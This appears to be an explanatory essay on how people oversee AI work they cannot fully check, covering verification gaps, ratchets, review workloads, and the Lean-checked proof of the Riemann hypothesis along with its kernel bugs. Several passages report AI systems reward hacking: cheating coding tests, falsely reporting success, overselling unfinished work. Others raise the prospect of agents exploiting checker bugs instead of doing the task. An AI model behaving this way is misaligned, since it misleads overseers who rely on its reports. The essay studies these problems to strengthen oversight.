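# Human oversight of AI work that people cannot check: specifications, feedback loops and ratchets

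## When people cannot check AI's work

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means monitoring what an AI system does and being able to reject, correct or stop it. Some laws require it, and most plans for using powerful AI safely rely on it somewhere. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, lists four things that make an overseer effective: power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Access to the facts is harder to maintain when AI is fast and capable, and an overseer who cannot tell good work from bad has no grounds for stopping the system, even with the power to do so.

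The *verification gap* is the difference between what an AI system can produce and what its overseers can reliably check. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this gap in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience. They worry about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because a firm can still profit from deploying it while others bear the risk. The model does not establish how wide the gap is in any given trade. The gap concerns what people know about an output rather than its quality, and much unchecked work may be correct.

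### Why a check can fail

Sometimes people cannot check AI's work because there is too much to read. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts offering full or partial solutions to 372 long-standing open problems in mathematics. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) attacked the release as pollution of the literature. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using it, and that this filter depends on a limited supply of human attention. Checking 722 manuscripts takes a great deal of that attention, whether or not the proofs are right.

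Programmers also have much more work to check. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose 51% in a year and the length of a change rose 106%, so each developer produced about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) explains that review used to keep up, though nobody had planned it that way, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it.

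Hiring more reviewers helps when there is too much work to check, but not when a decision must be made before any person could react. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise each step. A check can also take longer than the decision can wait. Wei (2025) notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that proposing a new diet takes one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years.

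A reviewer with plenty of time may still lack the skill to check the work. Manheim and Homewood distinguish errors that a reviewer misses through a slip, which another review can catch, from errors that reviewers don't understand well enough to see, which repeated review will not catch. AI may make the second kind more common, since its errors need not look like human ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the hypothetical example of an agent that builds a test for *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Few human researchers would do that, so few reviewers would look for it.

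The last reason is that no human can follow the argument. Bowkis and colleagues expect that some future AI research may rest on concepts people do not have, or on rules of thumb a system has learned from patterns across vast amounts of data. If this forecast is right, finding a better expert will not help.

People also miss errors in human work. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger in Proofs and Prompts, reports an AI search for counterexamples in 656 mathematics preprints from before August 2026. About 6% had a major error that required reworking a central claim, and another 30% had an error that was simple to fix. Preprints have not necessarily been refereed, so the figures mostly show how well authors check their own work. Still, the alternative to imperfectly overseen AI work is human work that also contains errors.

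### When checking is easier than producing

An overseer can sometimes judge a result without understanding how it was produced. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), the alignment researcher Leike gives the example of a chess spectator who can see who won without understanding the winning strategy. Leike considers this an instance of a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation.

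Many examples support him. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Cook (2024) observes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that guessing an encryption key is practically impossible, while testing a proposed key takes a split second. Anyone can check a proposed solution to a differential equation by substituting it back into the equation, however it was found. But Wei also lists cases where checking is no easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Preparation can make checking faster. An answer key makes a mathematics competition quick to mark, and good tests make code quick to check once somebody has done the work of writing them.

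Computer science offers both the best-known support for the principle that checking work is easier than doing it and a clear exception. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer, given suitable evidence. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are hard to solve. But NP by definition includes only problems that are easy to check in this way. Outside NP, checking can be harder than doing. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

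An overseer can partly avoid this problem by rejecting any program that comes without a proof that it will stop or an obvious reason why it will. The producer then has to supply the evidence, but the overseer will also reject good work that lacks evidence people can check.

Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is much easier than establishing that no flaws exist. In Leike's main example, which involves the easier task, one model writes a large program, another points to a suspicious line, and a person checks that line. He acknowledges that this may leave other bugs unfound. But approving a program for use requires some confidence about the bugs nobody has pointed out. Much of the disagreement over whether people can oversee stronger AI is about how far good fault-finding can substitute for that confidence.

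### Targets, checkers and loops

A *specification* is a statement, in prose or in a formal language, of what an output must satisfy. A *checker* is a program or procedure that determines whether the output satisfies it. For a program that sorts a list, the specification might be that the output is in ascending order. A checker can test this perfectly and still accept a program that always returns an empty list, because an empty list counts as sorted. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

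A checker can miss a real fault or report one that does not exist. *Trusting the Verifier*, from TPTP, a project that maintains test problems for theorem-proving programs, treats missed faults as more serious. It also recommends relying on weak systems that handle only small steps, because people can trust a simple checker more easily than a clever one.

A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which measuring an output changes what happens next. It has four parts. In a heating system, these are a target (20 degrees), a measurement (the thermometer reading), a comparison between the two, and a correction (the boiler switches on or off). AI developers rely on similar loops when they train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. A loop can only correct what it measures, so if the thermometer is beside the radiator, the boiler will switch off while the rest of the room is still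 cold.

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures from 2026 for coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

A *ratchet* is a loop that keeps a change only if it passes a test, and otherwise returns to the last accepted state. For example, Wei mentions the problem of fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. A program can propose thousands of arrangements, keep each valid one that beats the current best, and discard the rest. The best arrangement never gets worse, and nobody needs to understand how the program found it. This guarantee covers only what the test measures, although in this problem the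 test measures everything people want from a solution.

Most work is not easy to check. In November 2024, Leike wrote about the difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Building on his work, Bowkis and colleagues define a *crisp task* as one with clear criteria of success, on which experts reliably agree, such as proving a theorem. A *fuzzy task* lacks such criteria. *Benchmarking Real Work* adds that a task can be fuzzy because the goal is unclear, or because it is hard to tell whether a clear goal has been reached. Crisp tasks often contain fuzzy choices. For example, running an experiment may be crisp, while deciding which experiment would be informative is not.

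People can oversee some tasks that are hard to specify. For example, they find it hard to specify what makes a picture show a bus, but they judge such pictures well. A *hard-to-supervise task* is one on which human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carried light waves until experiment and a new theory led them to abandon the idea. Physicists could correct their mistake because later tests exposed it, but AI safety researchers may not be able to count on such correction.

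Training on human approval makes tasks that people cannot check more dangerous. It rewards whatever looks right to the judges, so the errors that survive will tend to be ones the judges do not notice. Some evidence suggests that errors are already concentrated where checks are weak. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models oversell sloppy or unfinished work mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. That is one researcher's experience, but benchmarks could not easily refute it because, as *Benchmarking Real Work* notes, they tend to leave out tasks that are hard to grade.

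### Before, during and after an action

An overseer can step in before, during or after an operation. Manheim and Homewood use *control* for measures that act before or during an operation to prevent a failure, and mostly reserve *oversight* for measures taken afterwards, such as detecting the failure, repairing it and giving people reasons to avoid the next one. Other writers use *oversight* more broadly. Langer and colleagues use it to mean monitoring and intervening, typically while the system is running. The broader sense is more useful for comparing proposals, provided each proposal specifies when the overseer acts.

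Oversight has different requirements depending on when it happens. Control during the work needs either limits written in advance or a person who can judge on the spot. Automatic flight guidance, for example, operates within set limits of altitude, speed and weather. Checking afterwards needs a way to notice mistakes and a way to correct them. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment if it spots it in time, but even a good audit can't undo the leak of a secret.

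### A reviewer with six hours

Suppose a coding agent makes 40 changes to a program each day, and a careful check of one change takes 45 minutes. Checking all of them would take 30 hours. The reviewer has six, enough for eight changes, or a fifth of the total. Suppose also that a check catches half of all flaws. If the reviewer picks changes at random, the chance of catching any particular flawed change is 0.2 × 0.5, or one in ten. The chance that ten independent flawed changes all pass is then

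(1 − 0.2 × 0.5)^10 ≈ 0.35

or about 35%. On average, nine of the ten get through.

The reviewer could instead spend nine minutes on every change. This would work better if a nine-minute look caught more than one flaw in ten, which seems likely for careless slips but doubtful for design mistakes. Using warning signs to choose which changes to check would also help. If a warning sign made flawed changes twice as likely to be checked, the chance of all ten passing would fall to about 11%.

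Assuming independence is optimistic because a single model may repeat the same mistake. Suppose all ten changes contain the same type of flaw, and the reviewer is equally likely to recognise that type every time or never. A check still catches half of all flaws on average, but the chance that all ten pass rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^10, about 55%.

The computer scientist Martin Monperrus argues that AI should replace people in reviewing what AI writes, because review works only when producer and checker run at similar speeds. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations already relied on agents to review code those same agents had written. The survey, described by Kerner (2026) in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, was sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Catalini and colleagues object that when one AI checks another, both can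 miss the same errors because of shared blind spots.

The best evidence on whether AI review eases reviewers' workload is discouraging, though weak. Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no correlation between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up. Perhaps the teams with the worst backlogs adopted it first, which would hide a benefit. Developers rated other measures as most useful: providing proper resources for review, having authors check their code more before submitting it, and saving reviewers' attention for what matters most.

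A ratchet makes the missed flaws accumulate. If one change in ten is flawed, four flawed changes arrive each day, and on average 3.6 of them are accepted. After 20 working days the program contains about 72 flaws. Later changes build on them, so removing an early flaw can mean redoing everything that depends on it. When a new change fails its test, the loop returns to the last accepted state, which still contains the old flaws.

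### Five questions for every case

A mathematical proof, a training run and a safety assessment have little in common, so comparing how people oversee them requires asking the same questions about each. The case of the coding agent and its reviewer gives example answers.

1. **Who writes the target?** Whoever gives the agent its tasks. If the agent also chose its own tasks, an error in the choice could spoil work that passed every test.
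2. **What measures the output?** Automated tests, if there are any, and the reviewer's reading of eight changes.
3. **What decides acceptance?** For those eight changes, the reviewer. The other 32 go in by default, which is easy to overlook when a company describes its process as having a human in the loop.
4. **What can be undone?** The code itself, at a cost that grows as later changes come to depend on it. Harm that the code has already done to users may be permanent.
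5. **What is left for people to judge?** Which eight changes to read, whether the tests cover what users need, and whether 40 changes a day is a pace worth keeping.

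## Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, is a statement about the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to all complex numbers except s = 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which they call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. If the hypothesis holds, the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x.

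On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the release consisted of a four-page note and an archive of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The archive held 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments. Alpöge had also drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

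Reading the code at a line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days, and the reader would probably understand little of it. The people who maintain Lean and its library checked the proof in one day and announced "full confidence" that it is correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Among AI work that people cannot check by reading, a formal proof is about the easiest to oversee, because a machine can test it against an exact target. Even so, people had to do several things that no machine could do.

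### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory a person could do this by hand, but there are too many steps, so mathematicians use software. The most popular such program among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft.

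The claim that every multiple of 4 is even means, formally, that if n = 4k for some whole number k, then n = 2m for some whole number m. A proof has to supply m, which is 2k, and then show that 4k = 2 × 2k. Lean checks that equation the same way whether a person, an AI system or a program trying things at random found 2k.

Most of Lean helps people write proofs by expanding abbreviations, filling in routine steps and reporting mistakes. Users do not have to trust any of this, because the finished proof goes to the *kernel*, a small program that tests every step against a fixed set of logical rules. If the kernel works properly, a mistake elsewhere in Lean should at worst cause Lean to reject a valid proof.

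Most proofs build on earlier results. Mathlib, a shared library with more than 700 contributors, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that a new proof can cite. It is the only library that Alpöge's code depends on directly.

Until recently, people wrote formal proofs themselves, which was slow. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its agents had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

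How a proof should be checked depends partly on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. This is a recommendation about precautions and doesn't imply that any particular model intends to deceive.

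Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published a guide to such precautions on the blog of the Xena Project, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It contains four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, and the communities used them as their checklist:

1. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean?
2. Does the code compile?
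3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Could the proof depend on a bug in the checker?

### Whether the statement is the right one

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right and compiles: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Someone could prove its negation and claim that a computer had checked a refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

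A bad definition can also make a theorem too easy. Suppose a library defined its own "zeta function" and set it equal to 1 everywhere. That function has no zeros, so the claim that all its non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2 would be vacuously true, and Lean's kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof of it. Lean checks only that a statement follows from the axioms, so people still have to check that it is the statement they wanted.

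People had already done most of this work for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that built the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. In words, the statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one. Excluding 1 keeps that choice from affecting the hypothesis. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the statement, and people read the definitions again by hand after the release.

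There is also a way to test the definition indirectly. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about ordinary whole numbers. If σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, the inequality is

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n for every n > 5040,

where γ is a constant, about 0.577. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to derive this inequality, and that the result passed its checks. The inequality does not mention the zeta function. Anyone who accepts Robin's theorem can therefore get from it to the Riemann hypothesis without relying on Mathlib's definition of zeta at all. Few specifications come with a second version as simple as this.

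The communities certified only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's archive also contains four theorems stating the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in arithmetic progressions, such as the primes ending in 7. Checkers that accepted the whole archive also accepted the proofs of these theorems, but the communities' certificate does not cover their wording. Mathematicians often use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for broader families of functions too. The release does not prove the hypothesis for those families, so a paper that assumes the broader version still relies on an unproved claim.

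For other recent proofs, it is harder to tell what has been proved. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. To know what Axiom's system proved, a reader must check about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have done this carefully. He writes that the system's success in proving the statement is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This is some evidence, since a wrong definition of a group would tend to make the list wrong and the theorem false. But it would not reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

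OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts included Lean code for 290 results, but in around 38 of these the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while its Lean file proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the paper and the code together could easily assume that the code proved the main theorem.

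Even when the written and formal versions state the same main theorem, their arguments may differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof for OpenAI's announced result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the prose proof it accompanies. An AI system that has to turn a flawed paragraph into code that compiles may prove the step another way, which leaves the paragraph flawed even though the theorem is correct.

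They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. This result covers every possible text, but people can still agree on what one short statement means. It is a bigger problem for plans to translate whole libraries by machine. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort but expect a hasty one to do lasting damage. A poor definition in a shared library is harder to fix once thousands of theorems use it.

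### Compiling the code and comparing the theorem

Lean compiles a library by checking its files and reporting any step that fails. Very long proofs require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims about the code until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also kept the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because unknown code can in principle delete files. Dozens of people reported that they had compiled the Riemann proof successfully, and all of them obtained the same raw proof file.

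A Lean proof can compile and still have gaps. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof while they work. They can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, and that axiom might be the statement they set out to prove. Volunteers searched Alpöge's archive and found no "sorry" and no new axioms. Its main theorems depend only on the three axioms that ordinary Lean proofs use.

They then had to rule out tricks like the zeta function that always equals 1. Someone wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and contains only the statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools, Comparator and a comparison mode of the checker con-leche, confirmed that this statement was the same as the theorem at the end of Alpöge's archive. Because the short file imports nothing from the archive, none of the 17 million lines there could change what the statement means. A reviewer could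 read the short file and Mathlib's definitions and let software check the archive.

The communities published their certificate before all the planned checks had finished. According to Maier, on the morning of November 22 Lean's own checker and four others had replayed and accepted every file, but a further run of Lean's default kernel over the complete exported proof was still going. So was the final stage of Comparator, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for. No check had rejected anything, and with so many complete, the unfinished runs gave little reason for doubt. Still, people had to decide that the evidence was already sufficient.

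### Bugs in the checker

All these checks depend on programs, and confidence in them fell in 2026. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI help. Collatz conjectured that you always reach 1 if you start with a positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof was wrong, but it passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate checker written by someone else in another programming language.

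*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how this happened. Lean allows definitions that refer to themselves inside another structure, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates these into a simpler form. If a definition had a parameter that it never used, the translation dropped it, and the kernel then failed to check the expression supplied for that parameter. Someone could put a badly formed expression there and make the kernel accept a proof of "False", the statement that never holds. Every statement follows from "False", so the same trick could have "refuted" any conjecture.

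Nanoda did check that position, but it had an unrelated bug. Its maintainers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, but Kumar had used the older version. In the disproof, the place that Lean's kernel ignored contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's design invites such errors. Lean stores each proof as a large object that other programs can recheck, and he thinks this forces too much complicated machinery into the kernel. In Robin Milner's older design, the kernel is a protected set of rules for making theorems, and proofs need not be stored. Paulson also knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. He conceded that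 Isabelle has had bugs too.

Two days later de Moura reported something close to a counterexample to Paulson's point about the record. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one the system found. Paulson's point mostly stands, because these bugs came from a deliberate search rather than from a proof somebody had put forward. De Moura concludes that checking with a second program still works, since the false disproof needed a different bug in each program, but that users must keep both up to date.

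Using several checkers can still make people overconfident. Two programs that fail rarely and independently will almost never both fail on the same proof by chance, but someone who wants a flawed proof accepted can search for one that exploits a weakness in each. Checkers can also share a weakness. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had ported that part from Lean.

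The Collatz bug was relevant to the Riemann proof. An author could reach it only by sending a definition straight to the kernel, skipping the checks that Lean normally runs first, and Maier notes that some of Alpöge's code also skips them. This is not improper, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that some people had begun to wonder whether AI agents might look for a kernel bug instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen an agent do so without being asked.

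His answer was to build a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. His first attempt, in July, justified each step in a second, simpler logic as it ran, which made it too slow to be practical. Its successor, con-leche, doesn't need to do this because its correctness proof covers every possible input. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any body of mathematics con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a collection of sets for which all its theorems are true. No such model could exist if one of the theorems were "False". The proof does not slow the checker down, and con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

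The proof still assumes that set theory is consistent, as most mathematicians do. Con-leche could also malfunction because of a fault in the compiler that turned it into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust, with a proof that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same method. Faults would now have to appear in two unrelated compilers to affect both versions.

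Two parts of this arrangement are circular in ways that might worry a reader. Lean's ordinary kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct, and Claude wrote both con-leche and much of the Riemann proof. For either to cause a false result here, a flaw in con-leche would have to survive its correctness proof, and Alpöge's code would have to exploit that flaw and also get past checkers that other people wrote in other languages. All of them accepted the Riemann proof. The chance that it rests on a bug is very small, and certainly smaller than the chance of an error in a long paper that two referees have read.

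### A committee and a 940-page draft

Certification is quick when the right statement already exists. OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions took much longer to assess. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI took the proof to a group of five physicists chaired by David Gross, who had neither expected nor asked for it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the group explains that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid. The physicists had to work out whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced.

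OpenAI's own formal test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had built was Yang–Mills theory. A different theory could also satisfy the general requirements for a quantum theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, a fault that proof checkers do not test for.

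The committee kept OpenAI's material private while it worked, which caused considerable controversy. In its statement of November 25 it defended a short delay, arguing that readers could then get the proof along with an account of what it established. But it also decided that the group applying such a policy should not set it, and released everything it still held, marked as unassessed. Such a delay improves accuracy but lets five people control what everyone else can check. By contrast, anyone could download the Riemann proof, and dozens did within a day.

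The third route is the traditional one, in which experts read the proof. On the same day as Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written entirely without AI. Vakil explained in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that Brian Conrad, whose judgement he trusted, had been studying the proof closely for months and that it looked good so far. The plan had been for Masullo to spend a year at Stanford polishing it. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems, which they had found with the help of different AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo describes the draft as far from ready.

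Masullo's draft came out a year early, and he was still working in Conrad's comments, so the episode is not a fair contest between people and machines. But it does show how much AI fault-finding can speed up the checking of a proof written in prose, since problems came to light in hours. As with the bugs in Leike's example, finding none would not have established that the 940 pages were correct. OpenAI's October manuscripts had a similar weakness. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error that a kernel would have rejected.

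### What a proof is for

The main complaint about Alpöge's proof is that it doesn't provide the understanding mathematicians most want from one. Most number theorists already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and they hoped a proof would explain why the primes behave as they do and supply ideas for other problems. As Maier puts it, nobody can currently explain the whole argument, including its author. DeMillo and Lipton's old view that people come to believe a theorem by reading and using it is hard to reconcile with accepting a theorem whose proof nobody can explain.

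Buzzard has made a related complaint about a proof he helped to check. He held a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem when Anthropic's agents completed the formalisation, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his verdict that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. But Fermat's Last Theorem is a special case, because mathematicians had known since the 1990s that it was true and had a proof they could read. A formal version could add only certainty, whereas mathematicians first learned that the Riemann hypothesis was true from its formal proof.

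That news is useful by itself. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and those that need only the classical version are now theorems. Mathematicians can use them without understanding Alpöge's argument, just as an engineer can use a formula from a handbook without understanding its proof.

Defenders of formal proof add that mathematicians have long relied on results they have not checked. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck": no researcher can verify everything that new work depends on, so people trust the authors they know and the journals they respect. A formal proof lets them rely on a stranger's result. This is a good answer to the worry about truth, but a weaker one to the complaint about understanding. A mathematician who cites a difficult paper unread can normally find somebody to explain it, but nobody can explain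 this proof.

People may come to understand the proof later. Alpöge expects that others will simplify it massively, and he plans to write it up and give talks about it. Formal proofs can be shortened, and Hales mentions an AI-written one, about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, that pruning cut from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. But that formal proof followed a human one, so people already knew the plan of the argument. Nobody has yet turned a proof of this size, with no readable original, into something a graduate student could learn. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose reaction Torres summarises, expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

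AI can also produce proofs that people can read. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Terence Tao compared it with two other AI-assisted results announced at the same time, both about the equations of fluid flow. People could read both, although one was incomplete. What a team asks for seems to matter, because rewarding an AI system only for code that compiles does nothing to encourage clear proofs.

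Alpöge published the Lean proof without a prose proof, so there could be no mismatch between the two. Once he or Claude explains how the argument works, readers will have to judge whether the explanation is faithful, and the mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues found in the Navier–Stokes case could happen again. The kernel doesn't check the explanation, so people could be badly misled about why the theorem is true even if the formal proof is correct.

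How much this matters depends on what the overseer has to decide. An overseer needs only the certificate to decide whether to rely on the Riemann hypothesis, but needs some grasp of the ideas to judge whether the proof's methods would work on another problem or where AI mathematicians should direct their effort next.

### The five questions for a formal proof

1. **Who writes the target?** Mathlib's contributors, more than a year before Alpöge's proof appeared. In the Yang–Mills case OpenAI first wrote its own. An independent target is harder to find outside mathematics: people who want proofs about software or physical systems usually have to write the statement from scratch.
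2. **What measures the output?** Kernels and comparison tools, which test whether the stated theorem follows from the axioms. They give the same verdict on an elegant proof and an unreadable one.
3. **What decides acceptance?** A kernel can reject a proof by itself, and no committee can overrule it. Acceptance took a group of volunteers who judged that enough checkers had agreed. They have no formal authority, and other mathematicians follow them because anyone can repeat the checks.
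4. **What can be undone?** A great deal. If someone finds another kernel bug, its developers can fix it and run the same proof file again, which is impossible with a referee's memory of a paper. Withdrawing the theorem would be harder once other results depended on it, although Lean does record which ones do.
5. **What is left for people to judge?** Whether a few lines of definitions mean what mathematicians intend, who deserves credit, and whether a true statement without an explanation is enough for the purpose.

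## Writing specifications for AI-written software

Other people had written and vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge's proof appeared. Ordinary software rarely starts with such a precise, vetted statement of what is wanted. Someone who asks an AI agent for a booking system usually has a rough idea, a few sentences of instructions and many unwritten assumptions. *Specification-driven development* is the proposal that people write down and review these assumptions, let AI write the code, and then check how the program behaves instead of reading the code line by line.

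A contributor to the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that people have little choice, because machine-written code is harder to understand than one's own and reviewing it soon uses up the time saved in writing. Programmers have given up reading code before. For decades, only a few specialists have needed to look at the machine instructions that compilers produce from programs. In *The New Code*, the OpenAI researcher Sean Grove (2025) compares keeping an agent's code and deleting the prompts to shredding source code and carefully storing the compiled file.

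The comparison with compilers is imperfect because an English request leaves many choices open, and an agent has to guess. A programming language defines what each instruction means, so people can tell when a compiler has made a mistake. The more guessing a specification removes, the more of the agent's code people can stop reading.

### From a prompt to a proof

Researchers disagree about what counts as a specification. Chechik, Kang and colleagues report in *Specification Engineering* that some participants at a September 2025 research seminar reserved the word for descriptions of expected behaviour, while others would apply it to nearly any software document, including code. The group decided to discuss the properties of specifications instead, such as how formal or readable they are. The most important property for oversight is how much of the checking a machine can do.

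A machine can do very little of the checking when requirements are written in prose. "Customers can cancel up to 24 hours before the booking starts" is easy to read, but it doesn't cover a customer in another time zone. The agent will choose how to handle that case, perhaps without mentioning it. Another O'Reilly contributor uses the term *oracle* for the person who must then decide whether the result is right. If the request was vague, the oracle has to make that decision again for every version the agent produces.

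An acceptance test turns part of that judgement into a program. For a booking at noon on Friday, one test cancels at 11 a.m. on Thursday and checks that a refund is given, and a second cancels at 1 p.m. on Thursday and checks that it is refused. These tests run the same way every time, but they cover only two cancellation times. *Property-based testing* covers more by checking a stated rule on thousands of random inputs.

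A contract has a *precondition*, which describes the inputs a piece of code must handle, and a *postcondition*, which limits what it may do with them. A program can check its contracts as it runs and stop when one fails. Some programming languages can enforce similar rules before the program runs. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on this range of methods, gives the example of multiplying two grids of numbers, which is possible only if the first has as many columns as the second has rows. In a language that records those sizes, code that breaks the rule won't compile.

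The most rigorous option is a full formal specification with a proof that the program meets it for every possible input. The proof checker con-leche has both. Such projects have mostly been small. The essay describes several that used Lean, including Amazon's access-control language Cedar, and says they were tens of thousands of lines long and took significant manual effort. That effort is now much less of an obstacle, as Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed.

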